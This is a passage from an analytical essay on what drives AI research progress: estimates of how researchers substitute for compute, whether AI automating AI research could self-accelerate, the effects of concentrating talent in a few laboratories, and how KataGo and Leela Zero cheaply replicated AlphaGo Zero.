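Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, assuming that researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones. They counted the number of such tests a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute needed to train a leading model. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing unless the laboratory can also run more large experiments.

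The two results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operation becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while leading models come to need a hundred times as many operations. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much relative to wages. Over the same years, laboratories devote a growing share of their research budget to compute. If they are buying operations, they are spending more on something that got cheaper, as one would expect if compute is a good substitute for researchers. But if the thing they are buying is full-size experiments, its price went up and they still spent more on it, which suggests they could not do without it.

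Both estimates are uncertain. Restricting the data to 2020 and later lowers the higher one to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. Calculating compute prices another way lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that determines whether there is a ceiling. Their staff figures also do not separate researchers from salespeople.

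### How much compute goes to experiments

The weakest input is research compute, which laboratories seldom disclose. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it equals one third of training compute at every laboratory in every year, based on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which implies that the rest was about nine times as large as the final runs, rather than a third as large.

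Much of the gap comes from what "training" is taken to include. Press reports on documents OpenAI showed investors listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years for accounting purposes. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it divides the two. Epoch AI assumed the research cost was spread over two years, so that the full amount was $2 billion, and added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion. It separately estimated that training the versions OpenAI released cost about $0.5 billion. By that estimate, most of the $3 billion OpenAI counted as training paid for something else.

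Whitfill and Wu took their ratio from OpenAI's broad use of the word but applied it to the training compute of released models, which corresponds to the narrow use. For 2024, their method would put OpenAI's research compute at less than $0.2 billion, while Epoch AI's figures leave $4.5 billion for everything other than final training runs. Some of that $4.5 billion went to generating artificial training data and training models that OpenAI never released, which are not experiments in the ordinary sense.

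If research compute were a constant share of training compute other than one third, the error would not affect the result, because a constant factor drops out of the calculation. A share that changes over time would affect it, and the share evidently does change. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, while its total spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The assumption is most harmful to the version based on large experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-size experiments a laboratory can run never changes, so it is impossible to estimate how laboratories trade them against staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

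OpenAI's spending pattern is not unique. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examined two Chinese companies that had to disclose their costs when they went public.

| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
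| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

These figures are shares of spending, not of computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments because researchers are waiting for results or looking for bugs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of cost. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough guess at the cost of one video model. Still, even companies with a small fraction of OpenAI's budget spend most of their research compute budget on something other than the models they release.

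Laboratories may not need to spend as much on experiments as they do. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in the first stage of training two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the operations and hardware used to develop each. About half would have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, or with eight H100 chips, half the number used to train the Stratego program Ataraxos.

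People evidently developed many useful methods without large experiments, which is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of zero for such experiments. But Barnett also found that among innovations that did need substantial resources, the amount needed has doubled every year. Laboratories can probably keep up, because the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about threefold a year, but a small project on a fixed budget cannot.

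Counting innovations also does little to measure their value. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, two changes accounted for most of the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and both helped mainly at large scale. If changes of this kind are in the half of Barnett's list that needed more compute, researchers limited to eight chips would have missed much more than half of the progress. The elasticity is probably between zero and 2.58, but the evidence doesn't show whether it is above or below 1.

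### AI systems as research labour

So far research effort has come from people, whose number grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. AI systems could change that. Suppose they could do everything a researcher does. Each gain in efficiency would then let a laboratory run more of them on the same chips, and research effort would grow in proportion to A. With A in place of I, the Jones equation becomes

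growth of A = θ × A^(λ − β).

If λ is greater than β (r > 1), growth speeds up as efficiency rises, even without new chips or staff. If r is below 1, as the estimate for Stockfish suggests, each round of progress adds less to research effort than the next round requires, and growth slows.

This calculation leaves out experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that r above 1 is enough for growth to keep accelerating only if the elasticity of substitution between AI labour and experimental compute is also above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort however many AI researchers a laboratory runs, as in the lower rows of the table on hiring. Growth could then keep accelerating only if past discoveries made new ones easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

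Current AI systems do only part of a researcher's work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much each improvement in AI models adds to research effort, and whether that is enough to produce the next improvement. They call acceleration self-sustaining if progress in AI capabilities keeps getting faster while human staff and compute stay the same. By their estimate, this requires research effort to rise by at least 15% for every point the best model gains on Epoch AI's capability index. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

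The 15% threshold comes from a two-step calculation. Across past models, each 2.72-fold increase in training compute has been associated with a gain of about 6.5 points. If an increase in algorithmic efficiency helps as much as an equal increase in compute, gaining one more point requires about 1/6.5, or 15%, more algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues then set r at 1, so 15% more efficiency requires 15% more research effort. So if a model that is one point better raises research effort by 15%, its successor will be another point better.

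They estimate the actual return at 9% per index point. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster, and one prominent trial found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that their gain from using Claude was about fourfold. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain works out to 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). A return of 15% per point would have required a gain of about tenfold.

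### How far to trust the comparison

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because staff reported it themselves. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers put their gain at 1.4- to twofold, which would give a return of only 2–4% a point. Even a true fourfold gain for engineers would raise research effort less than fourfold, because experiments also need compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that staff account for about a third of the cost of research. If that is right and other inputs stay fixed, quadrupling the staff's work would multiply research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, a return of about 3% a point.

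The models do not quite match either. The fourfold gain refers to Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points run to Opus 4.8.

Other weaknesses have the opposite effect. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the return has probably risen. If the first eight points raised productivity by half and the next eight brought it to four times its original level, the return would have been about 5% a point at first and 13% later, the latter being close to the threshold.

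The threshold is at least as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues get r = 1 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, assuming that both triple every year. The same shortcut gave a value three times too high for Stockfish. If r is also three times too high here, the threshold would be about 46%. Published estimates of efficiency growth also vary widely. The table changes only efficiency growth and keeps Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that effort triples every year.

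| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | r | Return needed per point on the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (first stage of training, small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (first stage of training, largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (whole process, highest estimate) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a return of 9% would meet the threshold. But if gains from better algorithms depend on growing training compute, efficiency gains at fixed compute add less capability than the calculation assumes, and the true threshold is higher. The finding that AI research is below the threshold is therefore a reasonable central guess, though the data don't establish it.

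The laboratories' own measures show a rapid rise in the use of AI for research, but it is hard to estimate from them how much that use adds to research progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code need not mean more discoveries. Anthropic also compared Claude with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. On tests of AI research skills, leading models beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they solved few of the complex debugging problems.

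OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. It did not give the starting share, but that must have been at most 1%, because a share cannot exceed 100%.

This figure allows a rough check on the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if laboratories divide their budgets sensibly, the return equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers, multiplied by a number for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates of that number from 2023 range from 0.15 to 0.3. A return of 9% would therefore require laboratories to spend 30–60% of their research budgets on running AI workers, and a return of 15% would require at least half. OpenAI's share was far below either level at the start of 2026, at least for coding. Either the 2023 estimates are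 out of date or the staff's reports of a fourfold gain are too generous, and quite possibly both.

### Capable AI researchers and plentiful ones

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to adding up research effort as a single quantity, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than a leading expert. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and distinguishes two ways AI progress helps. More capable models can do tasks that only humans could do before, and more efficient models do more work per chip on tasks they can already do.

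Research accelerates only if AI workers become more plentiful or efficient and also learn new tasks. If they can't learn new tasks, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research, however plentiful AI workers become. If they learn new tasks without becoming more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same limited AI labour over more work.

Tadepalli estimates a return for each, and both have to exceed 1. The central value for efficiency is 1.07 (95% range 0.45–2.52). Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year by staff growth of about 2.4-fold, which is the same shortcut as before. The value for the range of tasks is 3.45 (0.60–8.22). It is based on METR's measurements of the length of task, in human working time, that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. If tasks in AI research vary in length as METR's test tasks do, and length is what makes them hard,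 each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. These are strong assumptions, but outsiders have little other evidence. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but Tadepalli notes that the company publishes only the totals.

When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as a probability. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. The model leaves out limits on experimental and training compute. If AI labour cannot replace experiments, some of the cases he counts as accelerations would stall for lack of chips.

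An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as improving the efficiency of the low-level code that runs on chips. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double efficiency. The same limit applies when a system needs two processes that each use half of the compute and AI can improve only one. Reducing that process's compute use to nothing would double overall efficiency, and further progress would again depend on the other process.

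## What gathering skilled researchers in a few laboratories adds

Most models of research effort assume that researchers are interchangeable. Whitfill and Wu list this among the simplifying assumptions behind their estimates. Laboratories evidently disagree, since the press reported in 2025 that some of Meta's offers to individual researchers exceeded $100 million.

"Talent" can refer to the number of researchers in a field, their skill, or whether the good ones work together. Recruitment makes these easy to confuse. When Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, Meta gains what OpenAI loses, and the number and skill of researchers in the field stay the same. The field speeds up only if that person gets more done at Meta, or if their help is worth more to their new colleagues than to their old ones.

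### Why skilled people may achieve more together

Good judgement about experiments is worth more when it directs a larger budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research and development compute other than final training runs. A researcher whose choices made that spending 1% more productive would have been worth about $45 million that year. At a university with $100,000 of compute, the same improvement would be worth $1,000. The largest laboratories can therefore outbid everyone else for people who pick the right experiments, and those people may also contribute more to the field there than they would elsewhere.

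AI assistants probably strengthen this effect. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. As agents do more of the programming, progress depends more on the people who decide which ideas are worth trying.

A large project can also fail at any of many steps, so one person's failure may waste everybody else's work. The economist Michael Kremer analysed production of this kind in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has ten steps, each done by a different person, and that all ten must succeed. Experts succeed 99% of the time and average researchers 90%. If two laboratories have five of each, each laboratory completes its project 56% of the time, for an average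 of 1.12 successes between them. If one laboratory has all ten experts, it succeeds 90% of the time and the other 35%, for an average of 1.25. Grouping the experts raises the average number of successes by about 12% with the same researchers, whereas it would make no difference if their contributions simply added up.

Laboratories leave much of what they learn out of their papers, such as which ideas failed and which settings work only at large scale. People who change jobs take some of this knowledge with them. Elise Stern of Eurazeo, an investment firm that backed one of the new laboratories, thinks founders from leading laboratories have a "unique" view of what works at scale, according to in.gr's *Στελέχη των Big Tech «φεύγουν» και ιδρύουν startups* (2026). She has a financial interest in that view, but it is plausible, since OpenAI was able to retrain its Dota 2 program with a fifth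 of the original compute because the team already knew which settings to use.

A team that includes both researchers and engineers also tests ideas at full scale sooner, because its specialists can work on their parts at the same time, as they did on AlphaGo.

### What concentration costs

A team of 20 contains 190 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 200 contains 19,900. Managers can divide a large team into groups, but then someone has to divide the chips among the groups, and a good researcher can be left waiting for compute even at a laboratory that owns a great deal of it. Former Google employees say that the company's researchers must navigate internal politics to get computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*.

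Concentration may also reduce the number of independent attempts. If ten groups try different approaches and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. A laboratory that hires all of them and backs a single approach must raise that approach's chance from 10% to 65% to do as well. It may do so if the approach works only at a scale that none of the small groups could afford, though in that case the 10% estimate for each group was too high.

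The largest study of team size supports the worry about lost variety. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They measured whether a piece of work displaced what came before it with the index

D = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃).

Here n₁ is the number of later works that cite the new work but none of its references, n₂ the number that cite both, and n₃ the number that cite only the references. If 60 later works cite only the new work, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, D is 0.4. A high value means that later works mostly cite the new work without citing its references.

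Small teams scored higher on this index, while large teams more often developed recent, already popular ideas. Differences in subject explained little of the gap. Most of it remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, which suggests that it doesn't arise only from different people choosing different team sizes. However, team membership wasn't random, and people may form large teams when a problem is already well understood and mainly needs work.

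A large laboratory can also contain many small teams. Eight people at Google wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. The study of team size is therefore stronger evidence against putting everybody on one project than against putting everybody in one company. But a company's commercial interests may narrow the range of projects. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos found that AI researchers in companies tend to specialise in deep learning that needs a lot of data and compute, and to work less on other methods.

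Secrecy leads laboratories to duplicate work, and the amount of duplication depends on how many laboratories share the talent. If four of them run the same 100 experiments and publish nothing, the field runs 400 experiments to gain the knowledge of 100. Merging the four or publishing their results would end this duplication. A field with a few secretive rivals may therefore waste more effort than one with a single dominant laboratory or many open ones. Brookings warns that concentration could also weaken competition in research itself, which would remove one reason to work quickly.

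Job changes reduce secrecy between laboratories, and one that loses a third of its new hires within two years can't keep its methods to itself for long. According to *#2 AI Labs*, an online analysis of retention, 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. In the same analysis, engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, though this may partly reflect OpenAI's larger staff.

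### How concentrated the field has become

Many AI researchers have moved from universities to companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the shift in a 2023 paper in *Science*, which MIT Sloan summarises. They tracked where North American PhD graduates in AI went to work, who wrote the papers at leading conferences, who built the largest models and who held the record on 20 benchmarks, or standard tests.

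| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who joined companies | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Conference papers with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest models that came from companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time that companies, alone or with universities, held benchmark records | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Company hiring of AI faculty rose eightfold from 2006. Thompson and two colleagues used model size as a rough measure of compute and found that company models for image classification in 2021 were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. Thompson concluded that companies were pricing academics out.

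These figures show talent moving from one sector to another, but not that it is concentrated in a few organisations, because thousands of companies hire AI graduates. The evidence for concentration comes mainly from the models. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), a study of company research, finds that Google, OpenAI and Meta lead across its main measures. It also cites a finding that papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as other papers. The difference could be due to better researchers, more compute or more publicity.

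A survey of researchers in the United States gives a different impression of the gap in compute. CSET published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The survey team identified about 27,000 people who had published in leading AI venues and 3,900 people in company AI jobs, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Academics had spent less than company researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but the two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours. Academics may have used cheaper processors. Also, few company researchers probably train giant models, so compute can be highly concentrated even if a typical company researcher doesn't have much more of it than an academic.

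Ninety percent of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents who already used a lot of compute were more likely to want more.

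The 2022 survey is good evidence about what ordinary AI projects lacked at the time, but weaker evidence about what drives the leading models. Fewer than 2% of the people identified took part, and two thirds of those who completed the survey were academics. Hardly anyone would also call skill unimportant to their own best work. For 67% of respondents, their most significant project was also their most compute-intensive. Asked what had driven AI progress over the previous decade, 59% strongly agreed that compute had, and only 32% strongly agreed that more researchers had.

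### Staff growth and research growth

The leading laboratories have hired quickly. Early in the boom, Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees within a year and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to The Information. Epoch AI's counts imply that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 in 2026, but Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the plan to a push to sell to businesses.

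Job advertisements suggest that much of the recent growth is outside research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the openings listed in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. One advertisement can lead to several hires or none, so these shares are only a rough guide to hiring.

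Changes in the mix of research and other staff could make a large difference to estimates of research effort. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 employees, 400 of them researchers, triples its staff, with 12% of the new hires in research. It adds 240 researchers, so its research staff grows only 1.6-fold. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ratio of research to other staff stays constant, which looks doubtful if their data are extended to 2026.

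The counts have other weaknesses. Epoch AI warns that its figure for Google covers only the main AI division, while its figure for OpenAI includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work in other divisions. Companies also report staff numbers irregularly, so Epoch AI has to extrapolate the latest ones from growth over the previous six months. None of these figures measures how good the staff are.

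### Recruitment contests

In 2025, Meta made the most expensive recent attempt to gather talent. In June it agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, two young laboratories with founders from OpenAI. When both refused, Meta recruited a co-founder of each, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*.

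The new unit released its first model in April 2026, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* calls the model the first step in a longer plan. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* followed in July. In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presented what the company called its most capable models and reported leading results on tasks that AI agents do for people at home and at work. The same month, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that developers can download. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*, Meta claims that no US company has released a more powerful downloadable model. In November, Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) claimed that Muse Ember matched the best score of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost.

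Within a year and a half, the recruits had produced a full range of models. Their quality is less certain, because the claims about it are Meta's own. The comparison with Haiku relies on estimated costs, and the claim for Muse Spark Open leaves out Chinese developers, who are strong competitors in downloadable models.

The case is still informative because Meta already had plenty of compute when its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, so it seems to have lacked something other than chips. But while Meta changed its staff, it also changed its management and added compute, with planned capital spending for 2026 roughly twice what it spent in 2025.

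DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory behind DeepSeek-V3, built a strong team without bidding for famous people. Its technical report for that model lists about 200 contributors, including data annotators and business staff, and the company recruited many recent graduates of Chinese universities. This is evidence that a laboratory doesn't need established stars, but ability may still matter a lot, because DeepSeek may have recognised able people before they became expensive. John Jumper was a similar case at DeepMind, leading the AlphaFold team six months after his PhD (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*).

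Noam Shazeer moved from Google to OpenAI in June 2026, the same week that Jumper moved to Anthropic. Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper, had returned to Google in 2024 with part of his start-up's research team, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, and stayed less than two years. The Standard's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* reports that he was credited with helping Google's Gemini models close the gap with ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* says that Google brought him back to improve its reasoning models, and that these still had not caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. These accounts can both be true, and neither shows how good Gemini would have been without him.

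New laboratories with famous founders have so far raised money faster than they have produced results. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with about 20 former colleagues and raised $2 billion. By January 2026 it had launched one product, a tool for adapting existing models, and had lost three senior people to Meta and OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever launched in 2024, reached a valuation of $32 billion without a product. Three of the five founders of H Company, a French laboratory started partly by former DeepMind researchers, have left. These departures suggest that keeping a team together is harder than gathering one. But the laboratories are still very young, and research into new methods may not yield a product for years.

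By early May 2026, investors had put $18.8 billion into AI start-ups founded since the beginning of 2025, according to Dealroom figures reported by in.gr. David Silver of the AlphaGo team raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has a new company, AMI Labs, which raised $1 billion. Backers say that commercial pressure leaves the big laboratories little room for unusual ideas. If they are right, researchers who leave to found start-ups restore some of the variety that concentration removed.

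### Separating people from compute

Skilled researchers tend to go where the compute is, because good judgement is worth most where budgets are largest. Compute also goes to skilled teams, and some investors now guarantee new ones access to thousands of Nvidia's latest chips, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Wielka ucieczka z Big Tech. Start-upy przejmują najlepsze mózgi AI*. When a laboratory has excellent staff, many chips and good results, it is therefore hard to tell whether the staff or the chips produced the results. Knowing which came first isn't enough to tell either, since a researcher may join because a large cluster is on order.

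Laboratories bid for researchers just after a celebrated result, and such results usually owe something to luck. On average, a researcher's next result will therefore be less impressive, even if the researcher is as good as ever and the new employer is as well run as the old one.

A convincing test would vary people and compute separately. A funder could take many teams of known skill and assign them small or large compute budgets by lottery. As an invented example, suppose strong teams scored 100 points higher than weak teams when both had small budgets, and a large budget raised weak teams' scores by 100 points. If strong teams with large budgets scored 300 points higher than weak teams with small ones, 100 of those points would come from combining talent and compute, so there would be no single correct share to attribute to talent.

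To test the effect of placing people together, the funder would also have to randomly assign researchers of similar ability to shared or separate teams. Leading laboratories are unlikely to agree to this. They could instead publish staff numbers by seniority and role, as Cunningham and colleagues ask, which would at least let outsiders compare research output with the number of experienced researchers.

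*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), by the economist Fabian Waldinger, uses a rough natural experiment from other sciences. It compares German and Austrian university departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombs. Neither kind of loss depended much on how promising a department's research was. Losing 10% of the scientists reduced output by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades. Losing 10% of the facilities reduced output by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the departments recovered. Scientists mattered more than facilities in these departments, but a university department of the 1930s did not need anything like a modern computing cluster.

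The effects of single individuals look smaller. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, examines 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly in mid-career. The quality-adjusted output of these scientists' collaborators fell by 5–8% and did not recover. This decline does not include the loss of the scientists' own discoveries.

### Would others have found the same thing?

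Those who think progress depends on a few people can cite protein structure prediction, where about ten researchers at DeepMind overtook dozens of academic groups, and Meta, which had chips, data and thousands of engineers but still decided it needed different people. On this view, most researchers extend known methods, and without the few who find new ones, the field could spend years on the wrong approach.

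The opposing view is that when a discovery is close to what many people already know, whoever makes it only brings it about sooner, so their contribution is the time saved. Separate groups often reach the same idea, as DeepMind and the University of Edinburgh did with networks that predict Go moves. AlphaFold, too, built on academic groups' ideas.

A researcher who makes a discovery saves more time when fewer other groups are working on the problem. In a simple model where each of n other groups has a small chance h of making the discovery in any year, the expected wait without the original discoverer is about 1/(n × h) years. If h is 5%, the wait is about one year with 20 other groups and ten years with two.

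Both views can be right about different things. Which laboratory leads may depend heavily on a few people, because a lead of a few months is enough to win customers and attract more staff. The pace of the whole field depends on how long somebody else would have taken to have the same idea, which is probably not long in a crowded field. But when one laboratory recruits from the others, fewer groups are left to make a discovery it misses. If it hires the key people from ten of the 20 groups, the expected wait for such a discovery rises from one year to two.

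## How small teams catch up with the leader

Once a laboratory publishes a discovery, other teams don't have to rediscover it. After DeepMind published its AlphaGo Zero paper in October 2017, other programmers had the method and lacked only the computing power to reproduce the result.

### Copies of AlphaGo Zero

In *Zero performance*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto (2017) estimated how long it would take to repeat DeepMind's training on consumer hardware. A good consumer graphics card took about 9.3 seconds to choose a training move that took DeepMind's machines 0.4 seconds. At 200 moves a game and 29 million games, one card would need about 1,700 years. Pascutto hoped for 10 volunteers, or 80 with luck, which would cut the time to about 170 or 20 years. He also hoped readers would find a factor-of-100 mistake in his estimate.

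Nobody found such an error, but people in the discussion found ways to reduce the computing. A smaller network and shorter searches would cut it about 32-fold, though the program would play somewhat worse, and games from the small network could later train a larger one. Five days after his message, Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero. The Leela Zero page repeated the figure of 1,700 years and included a request for help from owners of graphics cards. More than 500 machines usually took part. The project began with a single-layer network and ended with one as deep as AlphaGo Zero's.

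Gary Linscott, a developer of the chess program Stockfish, announced another, Leela Chess Zero, in January 2018. By late April it played at about 2,700 Elo on good hardware, according to Albert Silver's *Leela Chess Zero* (2018). That month it won only one of its 28 games in a championship for chess programs, and only because its opponent crashed. In May 2019 it beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the final of the same championship.

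Facebook copied DeepMind's method with a company's budget. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained for 16 days on 2,000 graphics processors, which passed the best human Go players after nine days. A prototype from April 2018 had beaten four of the world's top 30 professionals by 20 games to none. It also beat Leela Zero, then half a year old, by 980 games to 18. Facebook released its code and networks in May 2018.

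David Wu then reached the same level with far less. He worked at Jane Street, a trading firm, and started KataGo as a personal project outside work. According to Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the firm helped him to run the training. The technical paper, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, allows a comparison of the copies with AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor:

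| Program | Training hardware | Total computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (DeepMind) | 5,000 TPUs for several days | 41 TPU-years | Stronger than AlphaGo Zero's three-day version |
| ELF OpenGo (Facebook) | 2,000 V100 graphics processors for about two weeks | 74 GPU-years | Prototype beat professionals 20–0 |
| Leela Zero (volunteers) | Hundreds of home computers for more than a year | About ten times KataGo's for equal strength | Eventually stronger than ELF |
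| KataGo (Wu) | About 27 V100 graphics processors for 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years | Won 239 of 400 games against ELF |

KataGo needed about a fiftieth of ELF's computing, on the same kind of chip. That comparison somewhat overstates KataGo's efficiency, because Facebook was trying to reproduce DeepMind's system faithfully, not to minimize computing, and spreading a two-week run over 2,000 processors wastes some of their work. The tenfold saving over Leela Zero is an understatement, because Leela Zero trained partly on games from ELF's networks, and Wu did not count the computing used to generate those games.

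### Which of KataGo's changes saved most

Wu removed his improvements one at a time and trained each reduced version for about two days. He then measured how much longer the full program would have needed if it had learned at that version's pace.

| Change | Saving in training time |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and the owner of each point on the board | 1.65-fold |
| Giving the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60-fold |
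| Go-specific inputs and small optimisations | 1.55-fold |
| Varying the length of the search from move to move | 1.37-fold |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30-fold |
| Trying unlikely moves, then leaving the failures out of the training data | 1.25-fold |

KataGo reduced its training compute most by getting more information out of each game. AlphaZero's network learns only who won each game. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, it needs many similar games to learn that the corner was the problem. KataGo also predicts who will own each point on the board at the end, so the errors in that prediction show which area it misjudged.

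The whole-board summary helps because the layers of a Go network mostly process small neighbourhoods, while the right local move can depend on a fight elsewhere or on who is ahead. Varying the search length resolves a conflict between learning to choose moves, which requires long searches, and learning to judge positions, which requires many finished games. KataGo searched thoroughly on a quarter of its moves, trained on those, and played the rest quickly to finish the game.

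The six factors multiply to 9.1, well short of 50. Wu suspects several of the savings grow in longer runs, and he attributes part of the rest to engineering differences. The four methods that would work in other games account for a factor of 3.6, and the two specific to Go account for 2.6.

### Why following costs less than leading

A follower already knows that the goal can be reached and roughly how, whereas the leader also has to pay for approaches that fail. If the leader's spending were divided as OpenAI's was in 2024, a follower that could skip everything but the final training run would spend about a tenth as much, even before making any improvements.

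A follower who knows the answer can also take shortcuts. DeepMind wanted to show that a program could learn Go from the rules alone, so it trained its program without human games or expert knowledge. David Fotland, the author of *The Many Faces of Go*, told Pascutto in a reply that he would begin with some human games, "since I'm not trying to prove a breakthrough". He expected his program to reach 7 dan in about six months with two graphics processors. Wu's Go-specific inputs are a similar shortcut.

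A published method saves other teams some experiments, though papers tend to leave out details. Tian and colleagues had to choose several settings missing from DeepMind's papers, including how strongly the search should favour rarely tried moves. After DeepMind disclosed more about AlphaZero in December 2018, the developers of Leela Chess Zero soon adopted the details, and their program became stronger and cheaper to train.

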